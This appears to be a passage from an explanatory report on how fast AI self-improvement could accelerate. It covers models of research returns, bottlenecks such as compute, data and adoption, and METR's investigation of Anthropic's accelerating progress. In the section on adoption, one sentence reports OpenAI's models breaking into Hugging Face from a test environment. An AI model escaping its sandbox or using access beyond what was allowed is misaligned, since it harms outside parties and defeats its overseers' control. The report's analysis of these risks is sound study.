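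The researchers had only an average rate of improvement for each subfield, not a year-by-year record of software quality. So they used Bayesian inference, starting with a deliberately wide range of values for λ and β and updating it on the little data they had. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes earlier work that used the same method and says the method amounts to updating on a single data point.

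The estimates are very uncertain. For language models, the 90% credible interval, the range that should contain the true value with 90% probability if the model is right, runs from 1.07 to 3.21. For the other two subfields, the intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. Language models are the most relevant of the three to current AI, and their whole interval lies above 1. However, this interval covers only uncertainty within the model and doesn't account for the possibility that papers are a bad measure of research effort.

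Ho and Whitfill think counting papers might well be a bad way to measure research input, because work on language models borrows from other fields and a count of language papers misses this. So they also tried measuring input at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. They estimated that spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software quality improved about threefold. They gave compute about two thirds of the weight in research input. If labour accounts for the rest, r would be about 0.96, just under the threshold.

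This result depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. Chan and colleagues cite a later finding that training efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months, which is more than sixfold growth a year instead of threefold. Using that rate in the same calculation raises r to about 1.6, which implies that the loop would accelerate, whereas the threefold estimate implies that it would not.

Computer chess provides better data, because the developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, measure how much each change improves its play and record how many tests they run. Epoch AI used these records to estimate an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below 1, but not by enough to rule out a value above 1. Epoch AI gave the chess result more weight than its estimates for four other kinds of software, whose central values were all above 1. However, a chess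 program is much narrower than a language model, and its developers may run out of good ideas sooner.

All these figures are far higher than the estimate of about 0.32 for the whole American economy, so returns to research seem unusually high in software. It is still unclear whether they are high enough.

### What a small difference in r would do

The uncertainty matters because modest changes in r produce very different takeoffs. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three subfields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β) = 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

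They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, today's estimated pace. The second then takes about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6. Nine doublings, which improve software quality 512-fold, take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then progress is more than ten times faster than at the start. At ten times today's speed, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks.

Lower values of r give very different results. The table holds β and the first doubling constant and varies only λ, which changes r.

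| r | λ | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Length of the ninth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.40 | 76% | about 17 months | about 2 weeks |
| 1.0 | 1.01 | 100% | about 40 months | 4.5 months |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 115% | about 75 months | about 14 months |

If r is 1.4, the later stages look like a fast takeoff, but if r is 0.8, the same improvement takes more than six years and progress keeps slowing. The estimate for chess is close to 0.8, and two of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals include 0.8, one of them barely. A government would need a much more precise estimate of r than anyone has before it could rely on the slower case.

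Even in the fastest case, the acceleration would be hard to notice at first. The second doubling takes only about a month less than the first, and estimates of software progress are too rough to reliably show such a small difference. But the last three doublings together take about two months.

The value of λ in this example seems too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, when they ought to get in each other's way at least a little. Ho and Whitfill accept that it is unrealistic and attribute it to limited data, but they hope the ratio λ/β is still about right. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.4, nine doublings take about 21 months instead of 17, so this flaw alone doesn't overturn the result.

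The starting pace could matter more. The example begins at today's speed, which assumes that replacing a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers makes no immediate difference. If the change cut the first doubling to one month, nine doublings would take about 17 months even with r at 0.8. In the model, cutting the first doubling to one month would require only about six times as much effective labour. When r is below 1, progress slows over time, but it could start very fast. Ho and Whitfill note that r mainly governs the long run and that the short run may be more complicated.

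The value of r must also fall below 1 eventually, because software cannot improve without limit on fixed hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Forethought guesses that efficiency could rise by between 6 and 16 factors of ten after AI automates AI research. If that guess is right, there would be ample room for the nine doublings in the example, which amount to fewer than three factors of ten. But r could fall below 1 long before the software reached its limit.

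### Generation time and the limits of acceleration

If every doubling in the 17-month example took 76% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. On a graph, software quality would rise to infinity as the curve approached a vertical line, called a *vertical asymptote*. This is impossible, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes it will happen. People who use these models usually expect them to fit for a while and then break down.

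Ord explains why acceleration could break down before software reaches its limit. Under full automation, the equation above becomes dA/dt = c × A^p, where c is a constant and p = 1 + λ − β. (Ord calls this exponent r. It is a different quantity from λ/β, but both are above 1 in the same cases.) In this equation, any p above 1 leads to a vertical asymptote, but growth can be faster than exponential without leading to one.

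Ord shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite at any finite date, as when dA/dt equals A × log(A). Such equations are a narrow special case if improvement is continuous. But real improvement is not continuous, because a lab has to find, build and test a better system before that system can help with the next one.

Suppose each round takes six months and squares the measure of software quality. Starting from 2, the measure would reach 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 after two years. The doubling time would shrink towards zero, so growth would be much faster than exponential. But by any given date the lab would have completed a finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain, so software quality could never become infinite.

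A vertical asymptote requires infinitely many rounds of improvement to fit into a finite time. Ord illustrates this with an idea from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers designing faster computers for themselves to run on. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes only one, because the researchers now work twice as fast. The third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

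Progress would have a vertical asymptote only if the generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough. If successive generations took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length would grow without limit, so there would be no asymptote. If the generation time does shrink quickly enough, the size of each generation's gain hardly matters, and adding the same fixed amount every time would be sufficient.

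Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, because some experiments and training runs will always need a minimum amount of time. He finds it plausible that progress would first accelerate as AI takes over from people and generation times shorten towards machine speed. Once they can shorten no further, progress would continue at a steady but much faster exponential rate, then level off as the systems approach some limit.

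In the 17-month example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. If the loop through a full training run still takes three months by then, and no shorter loop can make up the difference, each new model would have to bring more than five doublings at once to keep to the schedule. If the research could not produce such large gains in one round, takeoff would be slower than in the example.

If it could, institutions would see only a few models, each much more capable than the last. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. So a long generation time does not by itself make a takeoff slow in the sense that matters for planning, because people also need steps small enough to learn from.

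Even without a vertical asymptote, AI progress could be too fast for governments to keep up with. Ord points out that AI could make research ten times faster and keep it at that speed. The shape of the curve would not change, but a decade of progress at the human pace would happen every year. A legislature that needs three years to pass and implement a law would face thirty years of progress in that time, whether or not the curve later went to infinity.

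Rising growth rates show that progress is accelerating, but not where it will end, and no measurements over a limited period can settle this without strong assumptions about what happens next. Ord suggests requiring leading labs to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training by reinforcement learning. If those times were falling quickly, outsiders would have some evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

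### What the models leave out

All these equations contain A, the quality of the software, and nobody knows quite how to measure it. The number of automated researchers a lab can run depends on the cost of running each one, but the estimates of r for AI mostly use training efficiency instead. A new method might halve the cost of training a model without making the finished model any cheaper to run.

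A larger gap is that the models mostly describe AI researchers becoming more numerous, while "intelligence explosion" suggests that they become smarter. Ho and Whitfill write that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Similarly, Chan and colleagues write that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, gains in ability could matter more than the models allow, and r would be higher. But intelligence may also have grown more slowly than efficiency, in which case measuring output in intelligence would make r lower.

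Whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen at a roughly steady rate. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, and there is no agreed scale for measuring intelligence.

Estimates of r may also be unreliable because they draw on years when labs were rapidly adding computing power. Some methods, including the transformer architecture behind today's language models, bring large gains only at large scale. Part of the progress credited to research may therefore have come from adding chips, which would make the estimates too high for a period when the number of chips is fixed. But most estimates ignore improvements in post-training and in the tools around a model, which would make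 them too low. It is unclear which error is larger.

Economists built the basic equation for whole economies, in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but a software intelligence explosion could multiply the research workforce many times over in a few years. The equation sets no limit on how much work can happen in parallel, so it implies that an infinite workforce would make infinite progress instantly, even though real researchers would have to wait for their experiments. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version that prevents this, but its parameters are harder to estimate. The basic equation also leaves out shortages of compute and data, and tasks that AI cannot yet do.

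Ho and Whitfill think that researchers can learn little more from existing data and that experiments would now be more useful. Researchers could test, for example, how much of the improvement in software comes from better training data. Chan and colleagues add that a better estimate of r requires knowing how AI companies divide their research spending among human staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. Much of the data policymakers need is available only inside those companies.

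## What could keep the takeoff slow?

AI could take over most AI research and still speed it up much less than the equations suggest. Automated researchers would need chips for experiments and data to learn from, and they would have to wait for training runs to finish. People may still do some of the work, and the rest of the world may be slow to use what the labs build. Economists have tried to measure how much a shortage of computing power would matter, and there are some figures on adoption. The evidence for the other obstacles is mostly experience and argument.

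### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need chips to test ideas for better training methods. If a lab's workforce grows a thousandfold while its stock of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power. They might make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully, or most of them might be left waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is more likely. They combine research compute K and labour L into a single quantity of research effort:

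F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, and σ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how well one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, and a lab gets 100 times as much labour without adding any chips. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and even infinite labour could only double it. Whitfill and Wu show that in the second case, a software intelligence explosion would happen only if improvements got easier to find as software got better. They think this is fairly implausible, since progress would then accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers.

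The estimate of σ uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Wages rose sharply in that time relative to the price of a calculation. Labs responded by using more compute per employee, about 2.6% more for every 1% rise in the relative price of labour. That puts σ at 2.58, so on this version of the model a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

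Whitfill and Wu's other version assumes that experiments must grow with the models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one and so needs testing at close to full size. They therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its leading models.

This reverses the answer. Calculations got cheaper, but leading models grew so much that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when they have no substitute. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better software doesn't help either, because it makes experiments more productive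 only in the same proportion as the training runs they are meant to imitate.

The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu did not have figures for each lab's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In their data, every lab could therefore run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, whatever the price of compute, which probably pulls the estimate of σ towards zero. They warn that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The raw-compute estimate is not very robust either. It fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

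They suggest that an easy way to learn more is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Labs could get around the obstacle by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a lab could run 1,000 of them with the resources needed for one full-size test. A fixed advantage like this would not change the conditions for an explosion, but AI that kept getting better at extrapolating from small tests might.

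### Software gains that need scale

However, small tests can be misleading. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, reversed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. They also compared it with an LSTM, the kind of network commonly used for language before the transformer.

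At small scale, all the changes tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient in total. With other researchers' estimates for untested improvements included, the total gain was still less than 100-fold.

Much of the rest seems to come from improvements that help more at larger scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold gain from switching to an early type of transformer. Labs also found a better way to divide their compute between making models bigger and training them on more data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct.

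If they are right, much of the software progress seen so far would not continue once the number of chips stopped growing. An automated researcher limited to small experiments might also discard an idea as important as the transformer because it looked unimpressive at that scale. Both would slow a software intelligence explosion.

The study provides some evidence, but its experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and small errors in the trend can become large ones when it is extrapolated to far larger models. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

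Cunningham and colleagues also suggest another reading, that labs may have found methods suited to large scale because they kept getting more compute and looked for ways to use it. A lab with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that get more out of smaller runs, as academic researchers already do. It would also keep the enormous supply it had, along with every improvement that works at that scale.

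### Data

AI needs less new data for tasks where a computer can easily check its work. An AI system can write a million mathematics problems, attempt them all, and train its successor on the solutions that a program confirms. It can do much the same with code by running tests. The Transformer article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. The rules of chess determine who won, so AlphaZero could get as much practice as its computers could handle.

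Some results take a long time to judge, such as whether a legal strategy was wise or whether a manager will run a company well for decades. AI research includes both tasks like these and tasks that can be checked quickly. A computer can measure whether a change makes training faster, but a lab may have to use its chips on a research direction for a year before it finds out whether the work was worthwhile.

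Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, expects an intelligence explosion to be slowed considerably because much of the knowledge that AI would need is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. He imagines every employee at the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work to capture such knowledge. Reed suspects that gathering enough recordings to begin would take months and that the first attempt to use them would fail. He thinks such delays could stretch a takeoff by several years.

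There is already some evidence of a shortage of human experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for training AI, told Transformer that this shortage severely limits the work. To build tasks that train models to resist a certain kind of attack, he needs people who are very good at carrying out such attacks, and there aren't many of them. His account is first-hand, though he sells these environments and so may have an interest in saying they are hard to make.

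Davidson thinks the shortage will not last. A teenager needs something like 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed vastly more, so a much more efficient way of learning must exist. If automated researchers found one, a small amount of real-world data might be enough to check that it worked. But the comparison doesn't show how long such a method would take to find. Reed doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing fundamentally new approaches, though he and Davidson are both guessing, since nobody has done this research yet.

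### Work that AI cannot speed up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up all but 10 days of the work. If AI does its part ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, so it goes about 5 times as fast. If AI is a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days. However fast AI becomes, the project can't take less than 10 days, so the speed-up can't exceed tenfold. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

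The arithmetic is certain, but nobody knows how much work would be left over, or for how long. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the last 5% might include taste, creativity and bureaucracy. Companies sometimes find ways round such obstacles. In the 1990s, for instance, Indian drug makers avoided some of the difficulties of Western research and development by inventing much cheaper manufacturing methods, but this took years of trials and dealing with regulators.

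The share of tasks that only humans can do could also shrink as AI improves. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology lets a lab get more AI research from the same chips and, separately, reduces this human-only share. Only the second effect raises the limit on the speed-up. If each 1% improvement in technology cut the human-only share by 0.5%, a hundredfold improvement would cut it from 10% of tasks to 1%. If all tasks took equally long, the greatest possible speed-up would then rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. These numbers are illustrative, and the model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute.

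A tenfold limit on the speedup would not keep a takeoff slow, since a decade's worth of progress would still fit into a year. Progress would be limited to twice its earlier pace only if half of the work could not be automated at all. Anyone who relies on this obstacle must therefore believe that humans will keep doing a large part of AI research for a long time.

### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development. But he thinks that friction will grow as labs use more agents and compute, so that progress looks more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

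His main reason is that agents do well when they have one number to improve, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers balance many goals at once. In his experience, over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at other things. He also recalls that AutoML, a set of techniques for automatically finding better model designs, caused excitement when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022 but never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace top AI researchers any time soon.

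Lambert also expects rapidly diminishing returns from running many agents at once. A researcher gains a lot by going from working alone to directing three or four agents. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. AI managers could come up with the tasks instead, but he thinks they would soon have the same problem, since similar models tend to propose similar ideas.

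His last source of friction is that people decide which projects get a company's chips, and they are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth to AI without supervision. He calls this a fairly minor brake.

One experiment supports his point about diminishing returns. METR researchers had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress had roughly levelled off by the time they had spent a few thousand dollars. Spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer, at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The experiment covered only one task, and the agents' results came from a single run, so it is weak evidence about what later models could do.

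Lambert's case rests mostly on informed judgement about how labs work today. It is strongest for the next few years, when he still expects rapid progress. He also accepts that AI might soon be able to replace most remote workers. It is less clear why the limits on researchers in 2026 should apply to AI that manages research better than any human.

### Training time

If each training run takes three months, a lab that uses each model to help build the next can train at most four models a year in sequence, however many researchers it has. It also needs time for experiments before each run and for any safety tests afterwards.

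Some steps have to happen in order, which is one of the stronger obstacles to a fast takeoff. But if each new model brought as much progress as a year did at the earlier pace, four new models a year would still make a fast takeoff.

Training runs could also become shorter than three months. If a lab doubles the efficiency of its training, it can train an equally capable model on the same chips in about six weeks. It would probably prefer to spend the full three months training a better model, but in a race it could choose the shorter run. So training time makes a takeoff of a few days hard to imagine with today's methods, but it is much less of an obstacle to one that takes a year.

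### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even if AI research sped up greatly, AI might not improve as quickly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between *narrow* capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, and *broad* capabilities, which help it produce things of value in the wider economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could therefore improve quickly at optimisation, coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, but slowly at work that has no quick test.

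In their mathematical model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not, if each improvement in algorithms adds less to broad capabilities than the one before. This could happen if broad capabilities depend on data that is hard to get. AI might then produce extraordinary results in mathematics while hospitals work much as they did before.

Acceleration could also end within AI research itself, in what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can only improve one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve, and then progress from this source would stop. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that runs at 50% of maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

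These arguments are plausible but theoretical, and nobody has measured how much narrow progress carries over into broad progress. A system built only to do well on benchmarks might discover a way of learning from far fewer examples, which would make it better at nearly everything. Narrow skills can also be harmful on their own. Coding is close to hacking, so AI could become very dangerous while still mediocre at nursing or management.

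### Adoption at human speed

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should worry less about how quickly AI capabilities develop and more about how society uses them. They separate the invention of a technology from innovation, the development of useful products from it, and diffusion, its spread through society. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with a new language model. Building the model is invention, using it to make a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms in general to use the tool is diffusion.

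Diffusion tends to be slow because people have to change how they work. In his slides, Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories, which required businesses to reorganise. He cites figures showing that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Such figures go out of date quickly, but they show that people can have a tool without relying on it.

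Narayanan also argues that slow adoption holds back innovation. He thinks AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which it can only do where people let it work. Self-driving cars took decades partly because their makers could not safely let them learn by crashing over and over.

The history of technology adoption is good evidence that the economy would change more slowly than AI capabilities, but much weaker evidence that AI research would stay slow. AI companies can use a new model to help develop the next one without first persuading a law firm or a hospital to adopt it.

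In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, which is a problem for this view because Hugging Face had not chosen to adopt them. Slow adoption can delay many of AI's benefits and some of its harms, but it doesn't protect people from a system that acts without their permission.

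### Power, money and politics

The supply of chips can't keep growing at its present rate for long. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's computing capacity for AI grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would be almost 400 times as large after five years. Companies would have to find the electricity, factories and money for this growth, and at some point the economy may be too small to pay for it.

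Money could run short before then. Technologik quotes Dario Amodei as saying that a company could go bankrupt if it orders chips expecting its revenue to grow tenfold and the revenue grows only fivefold. AI companies therefore depend to some extent on the slow adopters Narayanan describes to pay for the next round of training.

Local opposition is already stopping some data-centre projects. In the United States, companies cancelled at least 20 in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. But this shows only that politics can stop particular projects, and companies may be able to build some of them elsewhere.

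How much a shortage of new data centres would slow a takeoff depends on how much compute AI research needs, which is unsettled. If experiments must grow with the models, or if the best improvements only work at ever larger scale, a shortage could slow research a lot. But a software intelligence explosion would by definition run on roughly the chips that companies already have, and protests over future data centres would not affect those chips. Governments could also restrict existing data centres, but that would be a deliberate choice rather than a natural obstacle.

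### Byrnes's case that the obstacles would not apply

Nearly all of these obstacles concern AI similar to today's. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that language models will never become superintelligent. He still expects a very fast takeoff, because he thinks somebody will eventually discover a different kind of AI that learns more like a human brain.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building one fit into the human genome, and brains of the same basic design have invented farming, computers and rockets without being redesigned for each task. He concludes that human intelligence relies on a fairly simple method that researchers haven't found yet. He guesses that AI using this method could reach human level on about one gaming graphics card, even during training.

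He thinks that once such AI began to look impressive, reaching superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, which could mean two years of calendar time or almost none. Training a system to the level of an adult human might take a couple of weeks.

If Byrnes is right, few of the obstacles in this section would matter. Researchers could run many full-size experiments on cheap hardware, and the AI would learn new subjects on its own, as people do, without vast numbers of examples. A small team could do the remaining research, so it would hardly matter whether AI could automate it. Slow adoption wouldn't delay superintelligence either, because Byrnes expects it to arrive before anyone has put the new AI to practical use.

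An obvious objection, based on Christiano's argument for gradual progress, is that if something so powerful were so easy to build, somebody would already have built it, or at least a worse version. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but points out that people took a very long time to put wheels on suitcases. He also argues that a slow takeoff needs a bottleneck that holds AI back for hundreds of person-years of research after it has become impressive, and he can't think of one for brain-like AI.

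This is a weak point in Byrnes's case, because people often fail to foresee the difficulties of a technology that doesn't exist yet. The brain shows that efficient general learning is possible, but not that 30 person-years would be enough to get from an impressive version to superintelligence, or that one graphics card could run it. Byrnes presents these numbers as guesses and says he does not expect to convince sceptical readers.

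Still, he gives a reason not to treat measurements of today's AI as limits on all AI. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train a superintelligence, and a government watching the largest data centres might see nothing unusual beforehand.

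## Has AI progress already begun to accelerate?

AI progress has probably begun to accelerate at one company, Anthropic. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks and published its results on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR is very uncertain about the size of the speed-up, and would not be surprised if it were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. Even so, this is the most direct public evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development.

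### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what they could see. It includes test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, figures for computing power and headcount, and Anthropic's spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

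METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's plainer summary, that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

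METR's estimate depends partly on unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR had data on three, which it knew only by codenames and which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

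Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, with Claude Mythos. That should worry anyone who plans to act once acceleration becomes visible, because an outsider could have followed every release and reasonably concluded that nothing much was happening.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. According to Infobae, it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its pace without that contribution would be about 1.2 times what it was before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

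People still do the most important parts of AI research. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, not by working fully autonomously. METR did see some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

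The figures of 12 and 2 could both be right. If AI made 55% of a company's work 12 times faster and left the rest as it was, the company would go about twice as fast. People may also take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that would not otherwise have been worth doing. For this reason, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work in a survey from May. The 349 technical workers who answered reported a median rise in value of between 1.4 and 2 times, according to METR's *Featured Research*, and METR saw reasons to doubt even that.

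In the report's opening, which uncutnews.ch published in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR lists several ways it could be wrong. It may have overestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to causes other than AI, or because Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to an ordinary pace would look like a speed-up.

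METR may equally have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

The reliance on easily checked tasks seems the most important of these problems, since AI could be improving much more slowly at everything else. It matters less for the feedback loop, which depends mainly on skill at such tasks.

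METR also looked for obstacles that might keep a takeoff slow, and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This matters because economists working from public data could not tell whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop an explosion. However, METR changed its view of the obstacles several times as it received more detailed information, and is not confident in its current view. Twelve months is also short compared with some of the delays sceptics have in mind.

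### What Anthropic removed

METR's report to Anthropic was about 100 pages long. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of obstacles. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and say which of them depended on the removed material. METR admits that the public now has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

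Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the question. METR writes that much of the unpublished evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are both unsure how to fit it together. Members of METR's team also disagreed with one another, though most who worked on the project accepted the estimate of a doubling.

Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a fair point, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check how much of the acceleration came from AI, which is the claim that matters most. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but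 said it was hard to know exactly how much.

METR's independence therefore matters more than usual. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for assessing risks, but it needs the access to models and free use of them that AI companies give it. This gives it some reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion it reached in February about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Alongside its November investigation, METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's verdict that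 the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

METR had not expected this result, writing that a clear acceleration would be surprising because improvements get harder to find and progress has relied on growing computing power. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who change their minds after seeing the data deserve somewhat more trust than people who find what they predicted, but nobody else can look at this data.

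### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

A few days before METR's report came out, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, quotes the amendment in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In it, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed that threshold.

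In September, Anthropic had still found no sustained doubling of its pace. According to Mowshowitz, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 that month. METR's report supersedes the September finding because METR had data up to the end of October, including data on a model that Anthropic was still training when it made its assessment. The report also gives an outside group's reading of the evidence rather than the company's.

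The two findings don't necessarily contradict each other. "At least 1.5 times" is consistent with 2, and METR's confidence interval starts at 1.5. A doubling that had only recently begun in September also could not yet have been sustained. But September's finding is no longer good evidence that AI research has not sped up much.

A company selling shares has a reason to tell investors that its technology is advancing quickly. But it faces legal trouble if it misleads them, so a filing is more trustworthy than an interview. Still, Anthropic commits to very little by writing "may imminently." McCandlish promised that the company would publish an analysis of its speed, including where it stands against the policy.

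On 12 September, while METR was still collecting data, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published a call for the industry to slow down. If METR is right, Anthropic was then moving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### Missing data and growing budgets

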